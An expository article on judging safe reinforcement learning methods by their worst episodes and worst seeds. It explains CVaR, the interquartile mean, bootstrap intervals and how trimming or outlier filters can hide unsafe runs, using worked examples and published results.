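# Judging safe reinforcement learning by its worst outcomes across random seeds

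## Returns, costs, seeds and episodes

In safe reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error while keeping some measure of harm, such as collisions, within a limit. Researchers usually train a method a few times, each time from a different random seed, and judge it by the mean reward and mean harm of the resulting policies. But the same method may produce a good driver from one seed, a car that barely moves from another, and occasionally a car that crashes. Some researchers therefore want reports to cover a trained policy's worst episodes, some want the worst of the trained policies, and some want the whole spread of results.

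### The constrained problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a simulated robot, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The state then changes, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. The total reward of an episode is its return. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which is now nearly always a neural network, and training adjusts the network to increase the return of later episodes.

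In safe reinforcement learning, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward at each step. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides a widely used set of simulated tasks of this kind. In some, a robot travels to a series of goals, pushes a box or presses buttons, and incurs cost when it enters a hazard zone, bumps into a pillar or displaces a fragile vase. In others, it runs as fast as it can and incurs cost for exceeding a speed limit. Higher reward tends to come with higher cost, because the quickest way to a goal often leads through a hazard.

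The standard formal version is the constrained Markov decision process. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) Write $R(\tau)$ for the total reward of an episode $\tau$ and $C(\tau)$ for its total cost, the episodic cost. A policy $\pi$ has expected return $J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$ and expected cost $J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]$, and the task is to solve

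$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is the budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use the common setting of $d = 25$ with episodes of at most 1,000 steps. In their running tasks each step over the speed limit costs one unit, so the budget allows 25 such steps per episode, on average. Nothing in the constraint forbids a single episode with 500 of them.

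Papers differ in how they take the expectation. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built for fast simulation, requires the expected cost to stay within $d$ from every starting state, which is stricter than requiring it on average over starting states. In practice it applies a weaker test, counting the final policy as safe if its average cost over 128 episodes is below 25. In training, learning algorithms commonly discount future costs, so that a cost many steps ahead weighs less than an immediate one, whereas evaluations add up the raw costs of whole episodes.

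### A price on cost

A popular way of solving the constrained problem is to put a price on cost and then solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The price is the Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda \ge 0$, and the policy maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d).$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a change of behaviour that adds 10 units of cost pays only if it brings more than 5 units of reward. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the two ways of getting the price wrong: too low a multiplier gives policies that break the constraint, and too high a multiplier gives timid policies with poor returns. Since nobody knows the right price in advance, most implementations adjust it during training by the rule

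$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\bigr),$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. Take $\eta = 0.01$ and a budget of 25. If the current policy's mean cost is 45, the price goes up by 0.2; if it is 15, the price comes down by 0.1. PPO-Lagrangian, a baseline in many comparisons, combines this rule with PPO, a standard algorithm for training policies.

The rule adjusts the multiplier with a lag. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the multiplier is a running sum of past violations. It keeps rising while cost is above the budget $d$, even if cost is already falling, and peaks only when cost crosses the budget. By then the multiplier is too high, so cost falls well below $d$ and the process reverses. They observed cost and multiplier oscillating this way throughout training. Runs of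 the same method can also finish with different multipliers.

The rule updates the multiplier using the mean cost of recent episodes within one run. As Tetteh and Fleming note, two policies with the same mean cost change the multiplier by the same amount, however differently their costs are spread over episodes. Each run has its own multiplier, so nothing in the procedure pushes a method's runs towards one another.

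### What a seed fixes

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) listed where training uses random numbers: the network's initial weights, the agent's exploratory actions, the selection of past experience for each update, and the environment if it is random. They gave each of these its own seeded generator, switched the graphics processor to deterministic arithmetic and kept hardware and software fixed. Separate runs then ended with identical weights, although the same program on a second machine gave a different learning curve. When they let one source of randomness vary at a time, training five networks for each on the Atari game Breakout, a single source was enough to change the scores substantially.

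They explain this as a cascade. A reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, whereas in ordinary supervised learning the data stay the same whatever the network does. Two agents that differ slightly in an early action therefore visit slightly different states, learn slightly different things from them, and then act even more differently.

Even a tiny initial difference can make training runs diverge. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles and measured how often a model that had failed admitted it. Repeating an identical configuration reproduced the result bit for bit, five times out of five. They then kept the seed and changed only how the program split each batch of data for processing, which would make no difference in exact arithmetic. Across six such configurations,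 rounding errors alone made the admission rate range from 0.19 to 0.85, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 0.33 and 0.46. Runs can also diverge later in training. The researchers restored one saved state from the middle of training and continued it ten times with fresh randomness. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the final admission rates ranged from 0.11 to 0.88. The reward in these experiments depended on solving puzzles, not on admitting failure, and Feng and colleagues argue that behaviour which training leaves loosely specified is the most likely to vary. This evidence comes from language models and may not fully apply to the cost of a simulated robot, which the multiplier does at least push towards a target.

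Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained two sets of driving policies with the same effective configuration. In the hardest setting, on the four seeds common to both sets, the two sets differed by 11.5 percentage points in their share of catastrophic episodes (those whose cost exceeded four times the budget).

A seed is better understood as a label for one long sequence of chance events than as a good or bad starting point, and a run as one draw from the distribution of policies that a method can produce. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) started pairs of runs on simulated control tasks from the same initial weights and the same first experience, with all later randomness independent. If some starting points were unlucky, the two runs in a pair should have done well or badly together, but the correlation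 between them was close to zero.

Outcomes can vary widely across seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) warned that averages over seeds can mislead. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), runs with the same environment, network architecture and update rule, and with similar training statistics, reached their goals between about 26% and 67% of the time.

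### Two tails in one table

Suppose a researcher trains $n$ runs and then evaluates each final policy for $m$ episodes. The costs form a table, with $C_{ij}$ the cost of episode $j$ under the policy from run $i$:

| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | … | Episode $m$ | Mean cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | $C_{11}$ | $C_{12}$ | … | $C_{1m}$ | $\bar{C}_1$ |
| Run 2 | $C_{21}$ | $C_{22}$ | … | $C_{2m}$ | $\bar{C}_2$ |
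| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Run $n$ | $C_{n1}$ | $C_{n2}$ | … | $C_{nm}$ | $\bar{C}_n$ |

A second table of the same shape holds the returns. The worst entries within a row are that policy's episode tail. The rows with the worst averages, shown in the last column, make up the method's seed tail. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction, proposing one measure of risk across training runs and another across repeated trials of a single fixed policy.

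Pooling all the entries into one figure destroys the distinction. Take ten runs with 100 episodes each, and suppose that 100 of the 1,000 episodes exceed the budget, a violation rate of 10%. Perhaps every policy fails in one episode out of ten. Or perhaps nine policies never fail and the tenth always does. The pooled rate is 10% either way. If $p_i$ is the violation rate of run $i$ and $\bar{p}$ the pooled rate, the variance of a single pass-or-fail outcome splits into a part within runs and a part between them:

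$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i-\bar{p})^2.$$

The left side is 0.09 in both cases. It comes entirely from variation within runs when every policy fails one time in ten, and entirely from differences between runs when one policy always fails.

The difference matters to anyone who has to pick a policy and use it. If one of ten policies always fails, the user can identify it in its first test episode and keep one of the other nine. If all ten policies fail one time in ten, there is no better one to choose, and a short test may not reveal the problem, because each policy has about a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of getting through ten episodes without a violation.

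Tetteh and Fleming's driving study pools violations over the episodes of all runs. For PPO-Lagrangian in the hardest setting, it reports a rate of 39.2%, or 196 of 500 episodes from ten runs. Ten policies that each fail in about 20 of 50 episodes would produce that rate, but so would four that fail almost every time and six that almost never do. The study treats the run as the unit when computing confidence intervals, which protects the comparison between methods but does not show which of these cases is closer to what happened.

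### Quantiles and CVaR

The quantile at level $u$, written $F^{-1}(u)$, is the smallest value with at least a share $u$ of outcomes at or below it. For example, at most one episode in ten has a cost above the 0.9 quantile. The quantile does not measure how far above it those episodes go.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure from finance, fills that gap by averaging over the tail. At level $\alpha$ it is the average of the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. For cost the worst outcomes are the highest, and for return they are the lowest:

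$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{cost}) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du, \qquad \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{return}) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{0}^{\alpha} F^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

So a high CVaR is bad for cost and good for return. With 100 evaluation episodes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate for cost is the average over the ten episodes with the highest cost.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* gives the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but its CVaR at level 0.1 is 100. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe when its CVaR at level 0.1 is within the budget, so this policy is not tail-safe. Its 0.9 quantile is 0, since exactly 90% of episodes have zero cost. Averaging every cost at or above that quantile would include all 100 episodes and give back the mean, which is why the definition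 of CVaR uses an integral.

Real results can look similar. *Saute RL* (2022) introduces a method that adds the remaining budget to the agent's observations. For one baseline on a car-navigation task, the paper reports a mean cost of 1.02, a 90% quantile of 0 and a 99% quantile of 39.

CVaR can be computed over the entries of one row of the table to measure the episode tail, or over the row averages to measure the seed tail. If a paper reports "CVaR" without specifying which, the definition is incomplete.

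The symbol $\alpha$ also has several meanings in these papers. Tetteh and Fleming use it for the share of episodes in the upper tail of cost. Chan and colleagues use it for the lower tail of performance and for the significance level of their statistical tests. In Stooke and colleagues' equations, it is a learning rate for the multiplier. Some authors label CVaR by the share of outcomes outside the tail, so "CVaR at 0.9" and "CVaR at 0.1" can both refer to the worst tenth. This report uses $\alpha$ only for the share of outcomes in the tail.

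### Two invented methods

To compare the different summaries, suppose a researcher trains two methods, A and B, ten times each with a cost budget of $d = 25$, and records each run's return and cost, averaged over its evaluation episodes.

| Run | A: return | A: mean cost | B: return | B: mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 19 | 21 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 19 | 22 | 20 | 11 |
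| 4 | 20 | 22 | 22 | 11 |
| 5 | 20 | 23 | 23 | 12 |
| 6 | 20 | 23 | 23 | 12 |
| 7 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| 8 | 21 | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| 9 | 21 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 10 | 22 | 26 | 25 | 90 |
| **Average** | **20** | **23** | **20** | **23** |

The run numbers only put each method's results in order, so run 3 of A has no connection with run 3 of B. Each entry is an average over episodes, so the table shows the seed tail of each method but not the episode tail of any policy. Both methods average a return of 20 and a cost of 23, two units under the budget.

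## The case for averages with confidence intervals

Most papers on safe reinforcement learning report one average return and one average cost for each method and task, and the more careful ones add a confidence interval to each. This practice is sound because the constraint limits expected cost, and PPO-Lagrangian and similar methods adjust their multiplier using only mean cost. Marking such a method down for its worst episodes, or for one bad seed, holds it to a standard that its designers never claimed it would meet.

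A user may also care about the average itself, because it is the expected cost of a policy trained from a random seed and deployed without further testing. A run with a cost of 90 counts fully toward that average. If harms add up, as repair bills do, a company that deploys a thousand such policies will incur a total cost of about a thousand times the average, even if costs vary widely between policies.

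Worst cases are also harder to estimate from a few seeds, because a worst case depends on a single run while an average uses them all. Suppose that one run in five is unsafe, as with method B above. A researcher who trains three runs has a 51% chance ($0.8^3$) of seeing no unsafe run, so the worst case in the paper depends largely on chance. It also depends on the number of runs, since the worst of twenty will usually be worse than the worst of three. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) object on similar grounds to papers that report the best of several runs, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They point out that the maximum of a few random results is a biased estimate, and that "train $N$ times and keep the best" is a different algorithm from the original and would itself need several trials.

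### Averages in Safety-Gymnasium

For each method on each task, Ji and colleagues report the mean return divided by that of PPO, which ignores the constraint, and the mean cost divided by the budget of 25. A cost figure of 1.00 or less is within the budget. On PointGoal1, for example, PPO-Lagrangian gets 0.47 and 1.50, which means just under half of PPO's return at a mean cost of 37.5. Colours mark the figures that exceed the budget and the method with the highest return among those within it. The results come from ten evaluation iterations over three seeds, and the tables give neither confidence intervals nor standard deviations.

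This layout fits nine methods and 26 tasks on one page, but very different sets of runs can have the same average. TRPO-Lagrangian, which applies the multiplier rule to a different training algorithm, has a normalised cost of 2.38 on a humanoid running task, or about 60 in raw units. Three runs with a cost of 60 each would average to that figure, and so would two runs with no cost and one with 180.

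A single task can also greatly change a method's average over tasks. On PointPush1, where a robot pushes a box, the method RCPO earned 5.3 times PPO's return. RCPO's normalised returns average 0.78 over the 20 navigation tasks in the table, but 0.55 without PointPush1. The usual remedy is the interquartile mean (IQM).

### The interquartile mean and the bootstrap

Current practice goes back to a study of Atari games by Agarwal and colleagues. Papers on the study's main benchmark mostly compared methods by median scores from three or five runs. To see how much luck could change these medians, Agarwal and colleagues trained several algorithms 100 times each on 26 games, then drew small sets of runs from the 100. The medians varied so much between sets that the published figures may have put two of the algorithms in the wrong order.

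They recommended the IQM instead, which takes three steps:

1. Train $N$ runs on each of $M$ tasks and put every run's score on a common scale. On Atari, 0 is random play and 1 is an average human player.
2. Sort all $K = MN$ scores into one list, whatever task they come from.
3. Discard the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and average the rest.

With the sorted scores written $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(K)}$ and $k$ equal to $K/4$ rounded down,

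$$\text{IQM} = \frac{1}{K-2k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{K-k} x_{(j)}.$$

The IQM discards more of the data than the mean does, but less than the median. Agarwal and colleagues criticize the mean because a few games can dominate it. Two of the algorithms they examined scored more than 50 times the human level on the game James Bond. They criticize the median because an algorithm can score zero on almost half of the games without lowering it. The IQM falls sharply in that case, and it needs far fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement. It is more precise than the mean when scores have heavy tails (when extreme values are common) and less precise when they follow a normal distribution. For RCPO's 20 navigation results, the IQM of the task averages is 0.50, close to the mean without PointPush1.

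The confidence interval comes from a stratified bootstrap, which imitates a repetition of the whole experiment using only the runs already in hand:

1. For each task separately, draw $N$ runs at random from its $N$ runs, putting each one back before the next draw. Some runs will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Compute the IQM of the resulting $MN$ scores.
3. Repeat both steps many times. Agarwal and colleagues used 50,000 repetitions.
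4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of all these IQMs as the ends of a 95% interval.

"Stratified" means resampling runs within each task, which keeps every task equally represented. The procedure works only if the available runs resemble those the algorithm would produce in general, and with few runs they may not. Agarwal and colleagues checked this on an algorithm trained 200 times. When they combined scores across 26 games, the intervals were about right with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. For the mean score on a single game, the bootstrap needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games even 30 left the intervals too narrow. A safe-RL paper that bootstraps five seeds on one task therefore has far fewer runs than the method needed to be reliable in this test.

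Many researchers have adopted this method. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores each run by its mean return over the last tenth of training and reports the interquartile mean (IQM) over seeds, with a confidence interval from 2,000 resamples. In safe reinforcement learning, *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) trains each method with five seeds on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and summarises the results by the IQMs of reward and cost.

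Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used the interquartile mean (IQM) to compare ways of correcting faulty reward functions in simulations of insulin dosing, traffic control and other tasks. They began with three seeds and later added six more to check that their findings were not due to luck. With nine runs, the IQM drops the two best and the two worst and averages the middle five. They preferred it to the mean because returns across seeds were heavy-tailed or bimodal (clustered in two groups) in several settings.

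### One constraint, many policies

The defence from expected cost justifies averaging over one policy's episodes, along a row of the table of costs, but not averaging across policies, down the last column. The constraint $J_C(\pi) \le d$ applies to a single policy $\pi$, and the expectation in it is over that policy's episodes. Ji and colleagues likewise define the acceptable policies as those that each keep their own expected cost within the budget. Two of method B's ten policies have mean costs of 50 and 90, so each breaks the constraint as stated, even though the other eight are well under budget.

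So the average over seeds needs a different justification. The example of the company with a thousand policies provides one, but it applies only when harms add up and the user either deploys many policies or chooses one blindly.

### Uncertainty and variation

A confidence interval might seem to make up for this, since a method with erratic runs gets a wide one. The standard formula, which *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) sets out, is

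$$\bar{x} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean over $n$ runs and $s$ their standard deviation. For mean cost it gives 21.9 to 24.1 for method A and 6.6 to 39.4 for method B. The second interval is rough, because B's costs are nothing like a normal distribution, but it does separate two methods with identical averages. A reader would conclude that A's average is within the budget of 25 and that B's may not be.

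The separation lasts only while there are few seeds. If the researcher trains 1,000 runs of B and finds costs in the same proportions as before, the interval shrinks to between 21.4 and 24.6, which is entirely within the budget, while one policy in five still has a cost of 50 or 90. As the microrobot paper explains, the standard deviation measures how much runs differ, and the interval measures uncertainty about their mean, so extra runs reduce the uncertainty without making the runs more alike. On Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark, the interval narrowed from about 90% of the mean at two seeds to 22% at five. The estimate of the mean became more precise, but the narrower interval doesn't show how alike the runs are.

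Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call it a misuse to present uncertainty as if it were variation. They trained PPO 100 times on each of 59 control tasks without safety constraints. On one, a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of runs failed, with returns near zero. The confidence interval for the interquartile mean covered only a small part of the range of results. The runs formed two groups, and even a band of one standard deviation on either side of the mean did not reach the lower group, the failed runs. Adding a standard deviation to the table helps, but readers may still not learn of the failures.

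Researchers can also report an interval and then ignore it. Milosevic and colleagues treat a method as feasible on a task if its average cost is below 25, and compare returns among the feasible methods. On RacecarCircle, CPO, an older method that tries to keep every update within the constraint, counts as feasible with an average cost of 21.5. The longer side of its confidence interval extends 32.4 from that average. Since cost cannot be negative, this must be the upper side, which reaches about 54, more than twice the limit.

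### What trimming removes

The IQM makes the problem worse. With ten runs, it drops two at each end:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 20 | 20 |
| IQM of return | 20 | 22.7 |
| Mean cost | 23 | 23 |
| IQM of cost | 23 | 11.7 |

The two methods rank equally by the mean. By the IQM, B earns more than A at half the cost, because trimming has removed B's two unsafe runs and the two that earned almost no return. If the unsafe runs had costs of 500 and 900 instead of 50 and 90, the IQM of cost would still be 11.7. Unlike the plain mean, the IQM doesn't count every run, so the argument about the company's total bill doesn't apply to it.

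A bootstrap interval restores some of the missing information, but again only when there are few runs. About a third of the resamples of B's ten runs contain three or more unsafe runs, which is too many for trimming to remove, so the upper end of the interval is above 30. With 1,000 runs in the same proportions, unsafe runs would make up close to 20% of nearly every resample. Trimming the most costly quarter would remove them, and the interval would narrow to around 11.7. In general, if fewer than a quarter of a method's runs are unsafe, training more seeds will make the IQM of cost look better and more certain.

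Pooling results over tasks can hide whole tasks as well as individual runs. With eight tasks and five seeds, Milosevic and colleagues have 40 runs per method, and an IQM of cost leaves out the ten with the highest costs. VT-MPO, one of their two new methods, has a cost of 303 on the task CarButton and about 60 on PointGoal, but less than 14 on each of the other six. If the summary chart pools costs on their common scale, trimming will remove almost exactly the ten runs from CarButton and PointGoal. Milosevic and colleagues also report results task by task and state that neither of their methods found an acceptable policy on these two, but a reader who looked only at the chart would not know this.

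The bimodal returns in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' study raise a similar question. Heavy tails are a good statistical reason to trim if the aim is a stable estimate of the middle. But when runs fall into a good group and a bad group, a user mainly needs to know the chance of a bad run. The IQM would completely exclude two failures in nine. For Tanaka and Mahmood's pendulum, trimming would discard 25 of the roughly 30 failed runs in every hundred.

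### A filter on episodes

OmniSafe's *Case Study*, part of the documentation for a safe reinforcement learning library, instead plots the distribution of episodic costs. The data are all the episodes from five seeds, over ten million steps of training on each of four tasks. The *Case Study* judges methods partly by their largest constraint violations, and finds that these are larger for PPO-Lagrangian than for a variant with a steadier multiplier. But its plots leave out every data point more than three standard deviations from the mean.

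This filter would have no effect on the averages of a few runs. In a sample of $n$ values, no value can lie more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ sample standard deviations from the mean, because an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation. The limit is 2.85 for ten runs and 1.79 for five. Method B's worst run, with a cost of 90, is only 2.5 standard deviations from the mean.

Among thousands of pooled episodes the filter can remove a great deal. Take a policy whose episodes cost either nothing or some fixed amount $c$, with a share $p$ of costly ones. The mean is $pc$ and the standard deviation $c\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a costly episode lies

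$$\frac{c - pc}{c\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations above the mean. This exceeds 3 whenever $p$ is below one in ten, and $c$ has cancelled out. If 5% of episodes are costly, the filter deletes all of them, whether each costs 100 or 1,000, and the policy appears to have no cost at all. Real costs take more than two values, so the effect will seldom be this clean. Still, the episodes most at risk of deletion are rare and expensive ones, which are the extremes that the case study set out to compare.

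### How far the defence holds

Trimming can be defended against some of this criticism because it removes the highest scores as well as the lowest, which protects readers from lucky runs. Without it, one exceptional seed could put a weak method at the top of a table, and authors have more reason to publish a lucky result than an unlucky one. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend showing the IQM beside a performance profile, and they urge authors to release the results of every run.

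The case for averages is persuasive for returns but much less so for cost, because the two ends of the cost distribution do not matter equally. Under a budget of 25, lowering a run's cost from 20 to 10 gains nothing, but a run with a cost of 90 breaks the constraint. Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean (IQM) for benchmark scores, where their main worry about the mean was that a few tasks with very high scores could dominate it. When researchers apply the IQM to cost, the top quarter it discards consists of the most dangerous runs.

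The same paper contains an average that suits cost better. Its "optimality gap" measures how far scores fall short of a target and gives no credit for exceeding it. Turned round for cost, this becomes the average excess over the budget,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\; \bar{C}_i - d).$$

The average excess cost is 0.1 for method A and 9 for method B. Every run enters the calculation, and low-cost runs cannot cancel high-cost ones. A supporter of averages can therefore answer much of the criticism by averaging only the excess cost, without trimming. This average still cannot distinguish many small violations from a few large ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generally recommends means with standard errors and cites the IQM with approval, but for safety-critical tasks it recommends adding worst-case and tail measures, including CVaR.

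## The case for measuring a trained policy's worst episodes

A run whose mean cost is within the budget adds nothing to the average excess cost. Run 3 of method B, with a mean cost of 11, is one example, but it may still include a few episodes with very high costs. Anyone about to install the policy on a robot would want to know about those episodes.

Supporters of episode-tail measures base their case on how people use these methods. An engineer trains several policies in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, then tests them, discards the bad ones and installs one. Only the installed policy can do harm after that, and it does so in the episodes that go badly, so supporters want to measure those episodes. The usual measure is the CVaR of episodic cost, computed along one row of the table of costs.

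### From training on the tail to testing it

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) made the argument with a toy problem in *WCSAC*. At each of an episode's two steps, the agent either moves, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stays put, for neither. The limit on expected cost is 1.95. A policy that moves nine times out of ten has an expected cost of 1.8, which is within the limit, but in 81% of episodes ($0.9^2$) it moves twice and has a cost of 2, above 1.95.

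So a policy can comply on average and still exceed the limit in most episodes, though here by only 0.05. Applying the limit to CVaR at level 0.1 would prevent this, but the agent could then move twice in at most 9.5% of episodes, and the best expected reward would fall from 1.95 to 1.095.

Their method, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), modifies SAC-Lagrangian, which applies a cost multiplier to the training algorithm SAC. SAC-Lagrangian has a cost critic, a network that predicts how much cost will follow a given action in a given state. WCSAC's critic predicts a variance $V$ as well as a mean $Q$. It treats future cost as normally distributed, which gives the tail a simple formula:

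$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = Q + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V},$$

with $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At $\alpha = 0.1$ this is the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. WCSAC penalises each action by its predicted tail instead of its predicted mean, and raises the multiplier when the predicted tail exceeds the limit.

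Yang and colleagues then tested the trained policies on a navigation task with a cost limit of 15, running 300 episodes per method and averaging the worst 30. Policies trained by plain SAC, which has no constraint, had a mean cost of 21.7 overall and 56.5 in the worst 30 episodes. SAC-Lagrangian lowered the overall mean to 14.3, just inside the limit, but its worst 30 episodes averaged 141.8. Those 30 episodes accounted for nearly all the cost, since 30 × 141.8 is almost equal to 300 × 14.3. WCSAC, set to $\alpha = 0.1$, lowered the average for the worst 30 to 14.3. Its return was −0.43, compared with 0.27 for SAC-Lagrangian and 0.97 for plain SAC.

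The 300 episodes came from three runs, 100 from each, in one pool, so the figure mixes the episode tail with the seed tail.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small maze in which limiting average cost and limiting cost in the worst episodes lead to different behaviour. The short route to the goal has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is there, and the long route always has a cost of 4. A guard is present in 15% of episodes, so the short route has an expected cost of 4.7, under the limit of 5. All ten SAC-Lagrangian runs took the short route. WCSAC, trained on the worst 5% of outcomes, learned the long route in six of ten runs. McCarthy and colleagues attribute its failures to overly cautious exploration, which can leave an agent stuck without taking either route. Their own method, ORAC, explores using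 optimistic estimates of reward and cost, and it found the long route in all ten runs. On larger tasks, they ran each final policy for 100 episodes and reported CVaR at levels 0.5 and 0.25.

### Predicted tails and measured tails

Testing is still useful for a policy trained against a CVaR limit, because the tail that a critic predicts during training is a different quantity from the tail of complete episodes.

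One reason to test a policy after training is that discounting during training can make costs late in an episode count for very little. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) first defines an episode's cost as a plain sum, then switches to discounted cost to make long tasks tractable and adjusts the budget to match. With the common discount factor of 0.99, fifty consecutive units of cost at the start of an episode have a discounted sum of 39.5. If the same fifty units begin at step 500, their sum, still discounted from the start of the episode, is 0.26. A test after training that adds up cost without discounting gives 50 in both cases. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) constrains the undiscounted cost of an episode and uses discounted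 cost only inside the critic, as an aid to learning.

The critic's prediction also depends on the current state. Suppose each episode has a new layout of hazards, which the agent can see, and one layout in ten always leads to a cost of 100 while the rest lead to none. Because the layout determines the cost, a perfect critic would, ignoring discounting, predict a tail of 100 at the start of the bad episodes and 0 in all the others. WCSAC adjusts its multiplier using the average prediction over stored states, which would be at most 10. With a budget of 25, the multiplier would decrease even though the CVaR over episodes is 100.

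The normal formula can also underestimate the tail cost. For the earlier policy that costs 100 in one episode out of ten and nothing otherwise, it gives about 63 instead of 100. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version that the normal approximation may underestimate cost, and they offer a second critic that learns the quantiles directly and leads to more cautious behavior.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the normal curve with one from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large events. Their method, EVO, looks only at episodes that cost more than average and fits the excess $z$ with a generalized Pareto distribution,

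$$P(Z \le z) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{\xi z}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and a larger $\xi$ means a heavier tail. It then requires the mean cost plus a high quantile of this excess to stay within the budget. In their data this curve fits the tail better than a normal one. The theory holds only above a sufficiently high threshold, however, and Gao and colleagues note that the fit can be poor when extreme costs are close to ordinary ones. They fit the curve to about 20 samples at a time, so they add reweighted data from earlier policies to steady it.

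Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, show that if a critic's predicted quantiles have a root-mean-square error of $\delta$, its CVaR at level $\alpha$ is wrong by at most $\delta/\sqrt{\alpha}$. At level 0.1, an error of 8 cost units in the quantiles could therefore make the CVaR wrong by about 25, an entire budget. Their method, SL-SAC, uses a quantile critic to choose actions but adjusts the multiplier by the CVaR of the actual costs of recent episodes. They argue that a critic that underestimated the tail early in training would otherwise leave the penalty too low.

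Having trained on the tail, Keswani and colleagues report only mean cost in their main results, from five seeds and 30 test episodes per policy. A little can still be inferred about the tail. Costs are never negative, so the worst tenth of episodes cannot contribute more than the whole total, and

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.1} \le 10 \times \text{mean cost}.$$

A mean cost of 2.5 or less guarantees that the tail cost is within a budget of 25. SL-SAC's mean cost is that low on three of the ten tasks, but on the other seven its tail cost could be above or below the budget. Gao and colleagues' main results don't show whether the tail cost is within budget either, because their finding of zero violations is based on curves of average cost over six seeds.

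### One test for standard methods

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming applied the same test to policies from five standard methods that constrain mean cost: PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, SAC-Lagrangian, CPO and FOCOPS. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes on fresh layouts, using the same layouts for every policy on a task. At every step the policy took its mean action instead of sampling one, so the randomness came mainly from the layouts. They computed CVaR at level 0.1 for each run from its ten costliest episodes, and only then averaged over runs, which avoids the mixing in the WCSAC test.

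The first experiment covers nine combinations of method and navigation task, most with three runs and none with more than four. None is tail-safe. The average tail for each combination ranges from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, though the highest figure comes from a single run.

These figures are alarming, but they are weaker evidence against reporting averages than they seem. In eight of the nine combinations the mean cost was over 25, so the averages alone would have been enough to reject them. In the ninth, CPO on PointGoal1, the mean cost was 19 and the tail cost was 139, but the return was only 2.9, while other methods reached returns of 25 on the same task.

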